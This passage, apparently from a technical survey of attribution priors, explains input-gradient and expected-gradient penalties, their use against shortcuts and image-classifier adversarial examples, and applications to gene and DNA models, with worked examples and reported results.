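Suppose a skin-lesion classifier correctly gives "benign" a probability of 0.999 on a photograph with a coloured patch. The loss-gradient penalty is 250,000 times smaller than it would be at a probability of 0.5, even if the logits depend on the patch just as strongly. So this penalty acts mainly on examples that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and it weakens as the network's predictions improve.

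Training can lower the penalty by making the network more sensitive. If the logits differ by 2 and d = 1, then p is 0.88 and the loss gradient has size 0.119. Doubling all the logits doubles d, but it also raises p to 0.98, so the loss gradient drops to 0.036.

The form used by Ross and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It is zero at p = 0.5, however large d is, because a small change there raises one log-probability exactly as much as it lowers the other. This probably matters less, because few training examples stay at exactly 0.5. Penalties on logits have no factor that depends on p, so confidence doesn't weaken them.

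Ross and Doshi-Velez compared several methods, including defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. Distillation made the loss gradients so small that the computer often rounded them to zero. Attacks that follow the gradient then left the images unchanged, so the network looked robust. But images altered to fool other networks fooled the distilled network at least as often as they fooled an undefended one.

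### Input gradients as explanations

A squared-gradient penalty counts as an attribution prior because the input gradient is itself an explanation. Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. On newsgroup posts, the two methods picked out the same words with similar weights. In another test, they joined measurements of iris flowers to breast-cancer records so that either half predicted the label. Removing the flower features at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81%, which shows that the network relied on them. The gradients revealed this reliance, but LIME found only one important feature, which came from the cancer records.

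Apart from saturation, input gradients have two well-known weaknesses. One is that they look noisy on photographs, with large values scattered over the image. Many tools therefore smooth them, for example by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the noise reflects how the network behaves, because ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the corner in the ReLU function. On three image datasets, the gradients became grainier as the function came closer to the standard ReLU. A smoothed heat map thus describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Ross and Doshi-Velez also worried that smoothing might hide a real sensitivity to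 background pixels. This is a reason to use the raw gradient in a penalty, since that sensitivity is part of what a developer wants to remove.

The other weakness is that the explanation depends on which output one differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that, because softmax uses only the differences between logits, adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on the image classifier VGG19. After the alteration, heat maps based on the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while the output probabilities and the heat maps based on them stayed the same.

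This lets training avoid a penalty on one logit. Suppose the "benign" logit is 3 times the patch feature and the "malignant" logit is 0. Subtracting 3 times the patch feature from both leaves the diagnosis equally dependent on the patch, but the penalty on the "benign" logit falls from 9 to 0. Penalising the correct class's logit would not prevent this in the skin-lesion data, where every patched image is benign. The Jacobian penalty does prevent it, because the most a shift can do is split the dependence into 1.5 and −1.5, which lowers the penalty from 9 to 4.5. Such a shift doesn't change penalties on the loss or on log-probabilities.

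Papers disagree on whether heat maps should use probabilities or logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) favours probabilities because they are the outputs people use, and reports that log-probabilities gave much the same heat maps, with few exceptions. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the scores of gradient methods fluctuated considerably between logits and probabilities, and logits located the relevant region better. For training, it seems more important that the penalty cannot be reduced just by shifting the logits, because gradient descent follows any direction that lowers the objective.

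Loss gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency term, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by up to 10.

If gradients are this easy to change, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like, more than the rule that separates the classes. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A gradient-norm penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6% but made the gradients better at identifying pixels that one can replace without causing errors. The penalised network's gradients even explained the unpenalised network better than that network's own gradients did. High scores on this test may therefore partly reflect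 finding the object in the picture, whether or not the network relies on it. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients or, failing that, to use them only on networks trained with this kind of regulariser.

### A linear example

If a lesion predicted its diagnosis perfectly, a network could ignore the patch without losing accuracy. Usually the shortcut is the less noisy signal, so ignoring it lowers accuracy.

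Let the target z have mean 0 and variance 1. The core feature is x₁ = z + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25, and the shortcut is x₂ = z. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its input gradient for the shortcut is simply w₂. The average squared error plus the penalty is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.25·w₁² + λ·w₂²

The first term measures how much of z the prediction misses, and the second measures how much noise it includes. Setting the derivatives with respect to both weights to zero gives w₁ = 4λ/(5λ + 1) and w₂ = 1/(5λ + 1). The last column of the table shows the error when the shortcut fails, meaning x₂ keeps its variance but is unrelated to z.

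| λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Error on the training distribution | Error after the shortcut breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Even a moderate penalty removes most of the damage, but no finite λ brings the shortcut weight to zero, because the squared penalty is almost flat near w₂ = 0, where a little more weight on the shortcut still reduces the error. A penalty on the absolute value, λ·|w₂|, keeps the same slope as w₂ approaches zero, and here it would remove the shortcut for any λ of 0.4 or more.

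Error on the training distribution rises with λ. A developer who picks λ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source will therefore pick λ = 0, since the shortcut works there too. To choose a better value, the developer must either have data in which the shortcut fails or accept some loss of accuracy.

Ross and colleagues saw similar mixtures in a small neural network. They trained it on toy images that either of two rules could classify. As they raised λ and annotated more examples, the network moved gradually from one rule to the other, and it used both over a wide range of these settings.

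Three variations on the example show how much depends on the form of the penalty:

- Without a mask, the penalty is λ·(w₁² + w₂²). At λ = 1 the weights are 0.29 and 0.36, and the shortcut keeps the larger weight at every λ because it is the cleaner feature. A general preference for small gradients doesn't favour the core feature.
- With a penalty on the gradient of the loss, the shortcut survives untouched. The weights (0, 1) make no errors, so the loss and its gradient are both zero on every example, and no value of λ changes the solution.
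- If the shortcut comes in different units, so that x₂ = 10z, the model needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. At λ = 1, the shortcut's contribution to the prediction would be 0.95 times z instead of 0.17 times z. A gradient measures change per unit, so rescaling a feature changes how strongly the penalty acts on it.

### Training on noisy inputs

A developer would get the same weights by adding random noise of variance λ to the shortcut in every training example instead of using the penalty. The noise is multiplied by w₂ in the prediction, so the average squared error rises by λ·w₂², which is exactly the penalty. The model then has two noisy measurements of z, with noise variances of 0.25 and λ, and least squares weights them in inverse proportion to those variances. At λ = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, as in the table. Intuitively, the shortcut weight never reaches zero because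 even a very noisy measurement of z contains some information about it.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that the equivalence holds approximately for nonlinear networks. Add independent noise with mean 0 and a small variance η² to every feature, expand the output y in a Taylor series, and average over the noise. For a target t, the squared error becomes approximately

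(y − t)² + η² · Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + η² · (y − t) · Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The terms with a single factor of noise average to zero. The middle term is a squared-gradient penalty with λ = η². The last term is a nuisance because it has no lower bound and requires second derivatives of the output.

Bishop's main result is that one can drop the last term. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best output for each input is the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order η². The errors y − t then nearly cancel when averaged over the targets, even if individual errors are large, so the last term contributes only at order η⁴. This argument applies only at the minimum. The two objectives differ elsewhere, so training may take different paths towards it.

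For cross-entropy with a single output y between 0 and 1, the penalty becomes

½ η² · Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² / (y(1 − y))

If y is the sigmoid of a logit f, this equals ½ η²·y(1 − y)·Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)². When the network's probabilities match the true label frequencies, it also equals ½ η² times the average squared gradient of the loss. Small input noise therefore loses its effect on confident predictions, just as the Drucker–Le Cun penalty does.

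The expansion breaks down for larger noise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so noise that moves an input from one linear piece to another can change the output in ways that the gradient at the original point does not capture. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) describe the equivalence as holding under certain conditions. Ross and colleagues note that an advantage of the penalty is that developers don't have to decide how to perturb a feature, which is a different problem for text than for photographs.

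### Robustness to adversarial examples

The unmasked penalty has mostly been used for problems other than shortcuts. Drucker and Le Cun wanted to improve accuracy on new data, and Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, later found that the penalty consistently improved accuracy on image tasks, especially with little training data. By then, most researchers who returned to the idea wanted protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error.

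The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. To first order, the loss increases by ε times the sum of the absolute loss gradients, so shrinking those gradients looks like a direct defence.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small convolutional networks with three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many fonts (notMNIST). They compared it with ordinary training, defensive distillation and adversarial training, which adds FGSM examples to the training data. Against examples made to fool other networks, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the attack strength used in its training. Against stronger attacks, the penalised networks generally did better. But attacks computed from a penalised network's own gradients still fooled it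 and all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against both these direct attacks and examples made from ordinary networks.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also studied two targeted attacks, which push the network towards a particular wrong answer. One (JSMA) changes a few pixels strongly, and the other (iterated TGSM) takes many small gradient steps. Some of the resulting digits looked like the target, so they showed 11 people 30 altered images each and asked for the most and second most plausible labels. All the images had fooled the network they were made for.

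| Judgement | Gradient penalty | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the target (MNIST) | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| People chose the target (SVHN) | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistake reasonable (MNIST) | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| Mistake reasonable (SVHN) | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the person found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit. The result suggests an attacker had to draw something closer to a real digit to fool the penalised network, which would mean the network relied more on the shapes people use. But the evidence is thin, because the p-values for the difference in unreasonable mistakes between penalised and ordinary networks were 0.07 and 0.08, and the study left out adversarially trained networks. It also penalised the gradient of summed log-probabilities, whereas the accuracy tests penalised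 the gradient of the loss.

Confidence in such defences soon fell, because many defences had made gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust, a failure known as gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, explain why small gradients are not enough. If the loss is the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class, a prediction becomes wrong when the loss reaches zero. The smallest input change that makes the prediction wrong is at least the gap between the current loss and zero, minus the error of the linear approximation, all divided by the size of the gradient. Dividing all the outputs by 10 shrinks the gradient and the gap by the same factor and changes no prediction. In a ReLU network, the loss may also rise steeply just beyond a flat spot, which makes the error of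 the linear approximation large.

Finlay and Oberman nevertheless defended the penalty, proving that for smooth networks the squared-gradient objective is an upper bound on the loss in a form of adversarial training that penalizes the attacker more for larger changes. They also reported results competitive with adversarial training, including under attacks that use no gradients. The penalty should use the sum of squared gradients when the attack is limited by the total Euclidean size of the change, and the sum of absolute gradients when it is limited by the change to each pixel.

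In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) judged that nobody had yet shown competitive results from gradient penalties on ImageNet. They penalised the sum of absolute loss gradients, rather than their squares, in a Swin Transformer, a modern image network with smooth activation functions. They tested it with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks, some of which don't use gradients. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the penalised network's accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. On unaltered images, the accuracies were 77.8%, 77.2% and 84.2% respectively.

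The penalty's effect depended heavily on the activation function. In another network, ResNet-50, the penalty gave 6.8% accuracy under attack with ReLU but about 30% with either of two smooth alternatives. Adversarial training reached 32% to 33% with all three activations. Double backpropagation has to differentiate the gradient, which in a ReLU network jumps instead of changing smoothly. This may also explain some of the disappointing earlier results.

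Adversarial training is still the usual benchmark, and gradient penalties come fairly close to it in smooth networks. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard test, adopted after gradient masking had inflated many earlier results. These include results from the era of single-step attacks such as FGSM, so the 2017 comparison is weak evidence of robustness by current standards. Researchers still work with Jacobian penalties. For example, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) estimates the norm from random directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) proposes a regulariser that needs no input derivatives, and compares the computation it requires with that of adversarial training on MNIST.

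## Training with expected gradients: smoothness, graph and sparsity priors

Squared-gradient penalties use gradients at the training examples, while a penalty on expected gradients uses gradients at points interpolated between them. Switching from the first to the second takes only a few lines of code but changes what the penalty measures.

### One training step

Erion and colleagues take the references from the batch that the network is already training on, which saves reading extra data. With a batch of 128 images and one reference per image, a step goes like this:

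1. Run the network on the batch and compute the task loss.
2. Shift the batch by one place, so that each image x gets another image from the batch as its reference x′.
3. Draw an α between 0 and 1 for each pair and form the blended input x′ + α(x − x′).
4. Run the network on the blends, compute the gradient of the correct class's output with respect to every pixel, and multiply it by (x − x′). The products are the attributions.
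5. Compute the penalty Ω from the attributions, multiply it by λ and add it to the task loss.
6. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights, which takes double backpropagation, and update the weights.

For k references per image, the program shifts the batch k times and averages the k products in step 4.

The PyTorch code that Su-In Lee's laboratory published on GitHub, under the name suinleelab, draws references from a dataset that the user supplies, preferably the whole training set. The version for older releases of TensorFlow alternates between updates on the task loss and updates on the penalty instead of adding the two. The TensorFlow example uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, so multiplying the penalty by a constant would hardly matter, and the learning rate, rather than λ, controls the penalty's strength.

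### Why one reference can be enough

When expected gradients are used to explain a prediction to a person, the attributions take 100 to 200 draws to settle, but Erion and colleagues trained their image models with one draw per example at each step (k = 1). They compare this to ordinary training, where each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of the loss and the errors average out over thousands of steps. Noise in the attributions should average out in the same way. One pass through the data includes tens of thousands of draws and uses every training example as a reference.

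Another test, on synthetic data, measured how quickly a penalty removed a model's dependence on one of two correlated features. Expected gradients with k = 1 had a convergence time of 0.150, compared with 0.250 for plain gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients, which used more samples per example. Raising k above 1 increased the total number of gradient computations that expected gradients needed.

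The comparison with batches is not quite right, though. Errors in the attributions cancel over many steps only if the penalty is proportional to the attribution, whereas most penalties square it or take its absolute value. Let φ be the exact attribution, σ² the variance of a single draw, and a the average of k independent draws. The expected square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

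E[a²] = φ² + σ²/k

The second term remains part of the objective throughout training, so the optimiser lowers the variance of the draws along with the attribution itself.

The surplus can be large. In the earlier example, f = x₁·x₂ with input (2, 3) and references (0, 0) and (2, 0), the first feature's exact attribution is 1.5, and its square is 2.25. A single draw gives 6α with the first reference and 0 with the second, so its expected square is 6. Averaging ten draws lowers this to about 2.6. For the second feature, the exact square is 20.25, and a single draw raises the expected square only to 24. Because the surplus differs between features, adjusting λ cannot remove it.

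In a linear model, estimating the attribution from a single draw (k = 1) doubles the average penalty. The gradient is the weight w everywhere, so the exact attribution is w(x − μ), where μ is the feature's mean, and its square averages w²·Var(x) over the data. A single draw gives w(x − x′), where x′ is another independent example. The difference between two independent examples has twice the variance of one, so the average penalty is 2·w²·Var(x). For any k it is (1 + 1/k)·w²·Var(x), and halving λ at k = 1 restores the exact penalty.

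Whether the bias does harm depends on what the penalty is for. At k = 1, the expected squared attribution is

E[ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² · (∂f/∂xᵢ)² ], with the gradient taken at the blended input.

This is a squared-gradient penalty that acts on blends instead of training examples and gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot in the feature. It reaches zero only if the gradient is zero at practically every blend of examples that differ in the feature. The exact attribution can be zero even when the gradients are not, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In the earlier example of f(x) = x with references −1 and 1, the exact attribution at x = 0 is 0, but every single draw has a square of 1. A developer who wants the network to stop using a feature should probably prefer the noisy version. One who wants the exact squared attribution can multiply two independent draws, since the expected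 product is φ², though individual products can be negative.

Absolute values, which appear in all three of Erion and colleagues' priors, also come out too large on average when the draws are noisy.

### Units and rare features

In a linear model, the factor Var(x) makes the expected-gradients penalty independent of the input's units, unlike the plain gradient penalty, which is just w². In the earlier linear example with a clean shortcut, expressing the shortcut in units ten times smaller raised its contribution at λ = 1 from 0.17 to 0.95 times the target. With expected gradients, the same change multiplies the variance by 100 and divides the squared weight by 100, so the contribution stays at 0.17 with exact attributions, or at 0.09 with k = 1.

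The drawback is that features that seldom vary get a small penalty on average. If a feature is 1 when a skin-lesion photograph has a coloured patch and 0 otherwise, and 43% of the photographs have one, its variance is about 0.25. A feature present in 1% of the photographs has a variance of about 0.01, so the same weight gets a penalty about 25 times smaller. A hospital logo that appears on every training image gets no penalty, because (x − x′) is always zero for it, although a plain gradient penalty would still apply and images from another hospital may lack the logo.

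Rescaling every feature to unit variance makes the expected-gradients and plain-gradients penalties agree in a linear model, apart from a constant. Erion and colleagues rescaled their gene and patient data this way, so differences in units can't explain why expected gradients did better than plain gradients on those data.

### Smoothness over pixels

Erion and colleagues wrote three penalties that compare features with each other and so need no target values. The one for images is the total variation of the heat map:

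Ω_pixel = Σ ( |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ| )

Here φᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over all pixels and images. The penalty corresponds to a prior belief that neighbouring pixels usually matter about equally but occasionally differ sharply.

A total variation penalty needs normalised attributions. Suppose three pixels in a row have attributions of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a total variation of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Dividing all the network's logits by 10 reduces this to 0.09 without changing any predicted class or making the map smoother. Erion and colleagues therefore divide each map by its standard deviation before computing the penalty. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so rescaling the outputs no longer lowers the penalty. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* similarly normalises both the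 model's word attributions and their targets before comparing them.

A model's expected-gradients map can also be uneven when its gradient map is smooth. For example, a linear model that uses only the average brightness of the picture has the same gradient at every pixel, but its expected-gradients map is a faint copy of the picture minus the average picture, with all the edges in it. The prior therefore penalises this model too, and presumably discourages dependence on sharp edges in general.

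Erion and colleagues tested the prior on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with the convolutional network VGG16. They tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that gave the smoothest maps while test accuracy stayed within 10% of an ordinary network's. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, so the error rate roughly doubled. But the network coped much better with random noise in the test images, with more than twice the ordinary network's accuracy at high noise levels. A penalty on the total variation of plain gradients did not achieve this.

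Most of this advantage requires accepting the loss of accuracy. When Erion and colleagues limited that loss to 1% instead of 10%, they reported an accuracy of 0.925, against 0.930 for the ordinary network, and both penalties gave only small gains in robustness. The two versions of their paper are hard to reconcile on MNIST, where they used the 1% limit in both. In the journal version, they describe the robustness as far greater than with the gradient penalty, but in the text of the preprint's supplement, they describe the two penalties as doing about equally well.

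A further comparison in the journal version suggests that the random draws matter more than the choice of references. Penalising standard integrated gradients gave much less robustness, while a variant with one fixed reference and a random α was much more robust than the other alternatives. Only the full method also highlighted important dark regions in the heat maps. The robustness results fit the algebra of k = 1, where the penalty acts on the gradient at each random point along the line, so gradients of opposite sign can't cancel. However, the experiment wasn't designed to test that explanation.

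On ImageNet, Erion and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 with the prior. Top-1 validation accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch with λ doubled. The heat maps became clearer, including those made with integrated gradients and plain gradients. Erion and colleagues conclude that the network itself processes pixels more smoothly. Maps from these two methods are better evidence for this than maps from expected gradients, the method used in training, but all three methods use the same derivatives, and none tests the effect of changing a pixel.

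The noise test changes pixels across the whole image and shows that the output depends less on small random disturbances. It can't show whether the network relies on the animal or the background, since the noise covers both. A developer who only wants robustness to Gaussian noise could also add such noise to the training images.

### A graph of related genes

For gene data, Erion and colleagues replace neighbouring pixels with genes that are known to interact. Let φ̄ᵢ be the average absolute attribution of gene i over all examples, and let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of the recorded interaction between genes i and j. The penalty is

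Ω_graph = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

so two strongly linked genes should matter about equally to the model overall, though their attributions may differ for a particular patient.

The task was to use gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a blood cancer, to predict how strongly drugs act on their tumour cells. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no test patient appeared in the training data. The interaction strengths were those given by HumanBase, a public database, for the tissue most closely related to the disease. Erion and colleagues first trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers. They then trained it for five more epochs (passes through the training data), alternating between the prediction loss and the graph penalty, with k = 10.

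Their measure of success was R², the share of the variation in drug response that the model explains. The penalised network did best, but the margins are small, since the published chart runs only from 0.34 to 0.40. The controls are more informative. Each row of this table compares ten trained networks of the stated kind with ten ordinary ones:

| Change to the ordinary network | p-value for the difference in R² |
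|---|---|
| Penalty with the real gene graph | 0.002 |
| Penalty with a randomised graph | 0.23 |
| Equal squared penalty on every attribution | 0.12 |
| Extra epochs with no penalty | 0.76 |

The randomised graph had as many links as the real one, but in random places. It didn't help, which suggests that the biological content of the graph matters, not just the presence of a penalty. Because the graph penalty isn't normalised, shrinking all attributions also lowers it, so its benefit could have come from shrinkage alone. But shrinking the attributions directly gave no significant gain (third row). Applying the graph penalty to plain gradients did not significantly help either.

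The p-value for the randomised graph is for a comparison with no graph, although a comparison with the real graph is more direct. The ten runs split the same 218 patients in different ways, so they are less independent than the t-test assumes and the p-values are probably too small. The prior also beat a graph convolutional network (p = 0.004), which builds the gene graph into its architecture, but lack of memory limited that network to a single graph layer.

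The biological checks are harder to interpret. Erion and colleagues ranked genes by attribution and looked for biological pathways (groups of genes that work together) over-represented near the top. They found more than 150 for the penalised network and two for the ordinary one. But the penalty encourages similar attributions among interacting genes, and genes in a pathway interact. An ordinary network can rely on one gene in place of a whole correlated pathway, and Erion and colleagues themselves say that this makes the result expected. The penalty, computed on the final attributions, fell by nearly two orders of magnitude, which confirms that the optimisation worked. The gain in R² on new patients is better evidence that the model changed in a useful way, although it doesn't show which genes the predictions depend on.

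### Few features from few patients

The sparsity prior asks a model to concentrate its attributions on a few features. The usual tool is an L1 penalty, a sum of absolute values. But an L1 penalty charges twice as much for one weight of size w as for p weights of size w/(2p) each, so it can prefer many tiny weights to one useful one. Erion and colleagues use the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With p features, the penalty is

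Ω_sparse = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ)

which equals minus twice the Gini coefficient. For four features, the coefficient is 0 if all attributions are equal, 0.5 if two features share everything equally, and 0.75 if one feature has it all. Multiplying every attribution by the same number changes nothing, so this prior needs no separate normalisation.

The data came from NHANES I, an American health survey of about 13,000 people with 35 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. The network had to predict who would be alive ten years later. Erion and colleagues trained on only 100 patients, chose λ with another 100 and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. At each step, every patient had 100 references, so the penalty acted on 10,000 blends.

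They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. The sparsity prior gave a higher average AUC than the standard alternatives and the sparsest models. The t-statistics below, from Erion and colleagues, compare the sparsity prior with other penalties over the 200 samples. A larger t-statistic means a more consistent advantage for the sparsity prior.

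| Compared with | t for AUC | t for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 penalty on plain gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

Both parts of the prior seem to matter, because predictions get worse when L1 replaces Gini or when plain gradients replace expected gradients. The method that comes closest is an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which doesn't use attributions. Dividing t by the square root of 200 gives the prior's average advantage in units of its spread across samples. This is 1.6 against no penalty but only 0.3 against the L1 weight penalty, so with a particular set of 100 patients the simpler weight penalty will often predict better.

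This is still the strongest statistical evidence for any of the three priors, because samples of 100 from 13,000 people hardly overlap, but it comes from a single dataset. One possible reason for the advantage over plain gradients is that a gradient penalty is computed only at the 100 training patients, while the blends cover much of the space between them.

The sparsity column is weaker evidence than the AUC column because it reports the Gini coefficient of expected gradients, the quantity that the prior raises during training. Erion and colleagues hope that sparse models will let doctors assess risk with fewer laboratory tests. One could test this by replacing the low-ranked laboratory values with their averages and checking whether the predictions stay accurate.

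### Priors learnt from descriptions of genes

Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, learned the desired pattern instead of requiring someone to write it down. For each gene, they collected four facts that might bear on its importance, such as whether it regulates other genes and how strongly it interacts with them. A second, small network predicts an importance score from these facts. The penalty is the absolute difference between the main network's expected gradients and the predicted scores, and training alternates between the two networks. The second network can't just copy the attributions of 12,326 genes, because it has only four facts about each.

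They tested this on two tasks, predicting the level of an Alzheimer's-related protein in brain tissue and predicting the response of leukaemia cells to the drug dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data:

| Model | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
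| Gene facts as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Learnt prior with random numbers as facts | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learnt prior with real facts | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The real facts did better than random numbers in both tasks, just as the real gene graph did better than a randomised one. But the standard errors are about as large as the differences, and on the leukaemia task an ordinary weight penalty achieved roughly two thirds of the gain.

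A synthetic test gives more direct evidence of which features the networks rely on. Weinberger and colleagues hid two informative features among 50 to 1,000 features of pure noise and trained on 200 examples. Networks with the learnt prior kept their accuracy far better as the number of noise features grew. Noise features carry no information about the label, so using them can only add errors, and higher accuracy on new data means that the network used them less. However, the task favoured the learnt prior, which was given each feature's mean and standard deviation. These were the same for all the noise features apart from sampling error, so they probably came close to revealing which features to ignore.

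### Motifs in DNA

Attribution priors suit genomics because researchers often want the explanation more than the prediction. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA patterns, or motifs, of about 6 to 20 letters. A network that predicts binding from DNA should have high attributions on the motifs and low ones elsewhere. But two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights often have high attributions on different letters.

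*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) proposed a prior for this problem. A Fourier transform splits the attributions along the DNA into low and high frequencies, and the penalty grows with the share of the signal at frequencies too high to belong to a motif. Tseng et al. assumed that motifs are at least six or seven letters long. Because the penalty depends on the share, shrinking all the attributions equally doesn't reduce it. For speed, they computed the training attributions from input gradients, not expected gradients.

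They judged the results with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method that compares each sequence with shuffled versions of itself. This avoids the most obvious circularity, which would be to test the networks on the same attributions used to train them. Attributions became more alike across random starts in all eight combinations of dataset and model type. For one protein, the similarity between a network trained on all the data and one trained on 1% of it tripled, from 78 to 233. Prediction also improved slightly in the models that classify a sequence as bound or unbound. For example, the accuracy of the best of 30 networks for that protein rose from 88.0% to 88.3%.

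Tseng and colleagues also compared their prior with the smoothness and sparsity priors. The second and third columns show how well the highest attributions overlapped with experimentally measured binding regions, on a scale up to 1:

| Prior | Overlap, default λ | Overlap, λ tuned for prediction | Validation loss, λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.268 |
| Sparsity | 0.619 | 0.597 | 0.269 |
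| Fourier (λ not tuned) | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.262 |

Without any prior, the overlap was 0.595. At the default strength, the two older priors matched the Fourier prior on overlap, but their predictions were significantly worse, and the smoothness prior's were worse than those with no prior. Tuning λ recovered most of the accuracy but lost most of the gain in overlap. Tseng and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Total variation penalizes every rise into a motif and every fall out of it, so each additional motif adds to the penalty. The sparsity prior is lowest when a single letter has all the attribution. Both therefore penalize a correct model of DNA with several motifs, while the Fourier prior allows any number of motifs if their edges are fairly gradual. A general preference for smooth or sparse attributions can be wrong for a particular subject.

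In one test, they simulated DNA with a feature resembling a shortcut: the background around the motifs had up to 4 percentage points more of the letters G and C in positive examples than in negative ones. Networks trained with the Fourier prior appeared to rely less on this imbalance. However, reliance was measured using attributions, by comparing the network's scores for G and C in the background with those for A and T. Changing the background letters and recording the predictions would have been more direct.

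### Work since 2025

*Regularization via gradient attribution for multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* adds two attribution penalties to a network that marks lesions in brain scans. One penalizes low attribution on lesions that the network missed, and the other penalizes high attribution on healthy tissue that it wrongly marked. Training applies the penalties only every few batches so that they don't overwhelm the main task. The attributions come from feature maps inside the network, not from expected gradients.

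In genomics, most researchers still compute attributions after training. *Position* (2026), a conference paper that calls for better evaluation of explanation methods for genomic models, lists integrated gradients and plain gradients among the most common methods. *scHFBiMamba* (2026) also applies expected gradients after training, using 1,000 training cells as references, to find genes that distinguish diseased heart cells from healthy ones. It then sets the attributions of mitochondrial genes to zero. This removes those genes from the explanation but doesn't change how much the network depends on them, whereas an attribution prior would try to change the network.

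Other methods guide training without gradient attributions. *AttnGen* (2026) uses attention weights, which are importance scores that the network produces in the forward pass, and gives the difficulty of building gradient attributions into the training loop as its reason. *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2026) starts from lists of genes already known to matter in a disease. It computes the distance between each pair of patients on those genes alone and in a hidden layer of the network, then penalises the squared difference between the two distances, after rescaling. This pulls the hidden layer towards the known genes without computing attributions.

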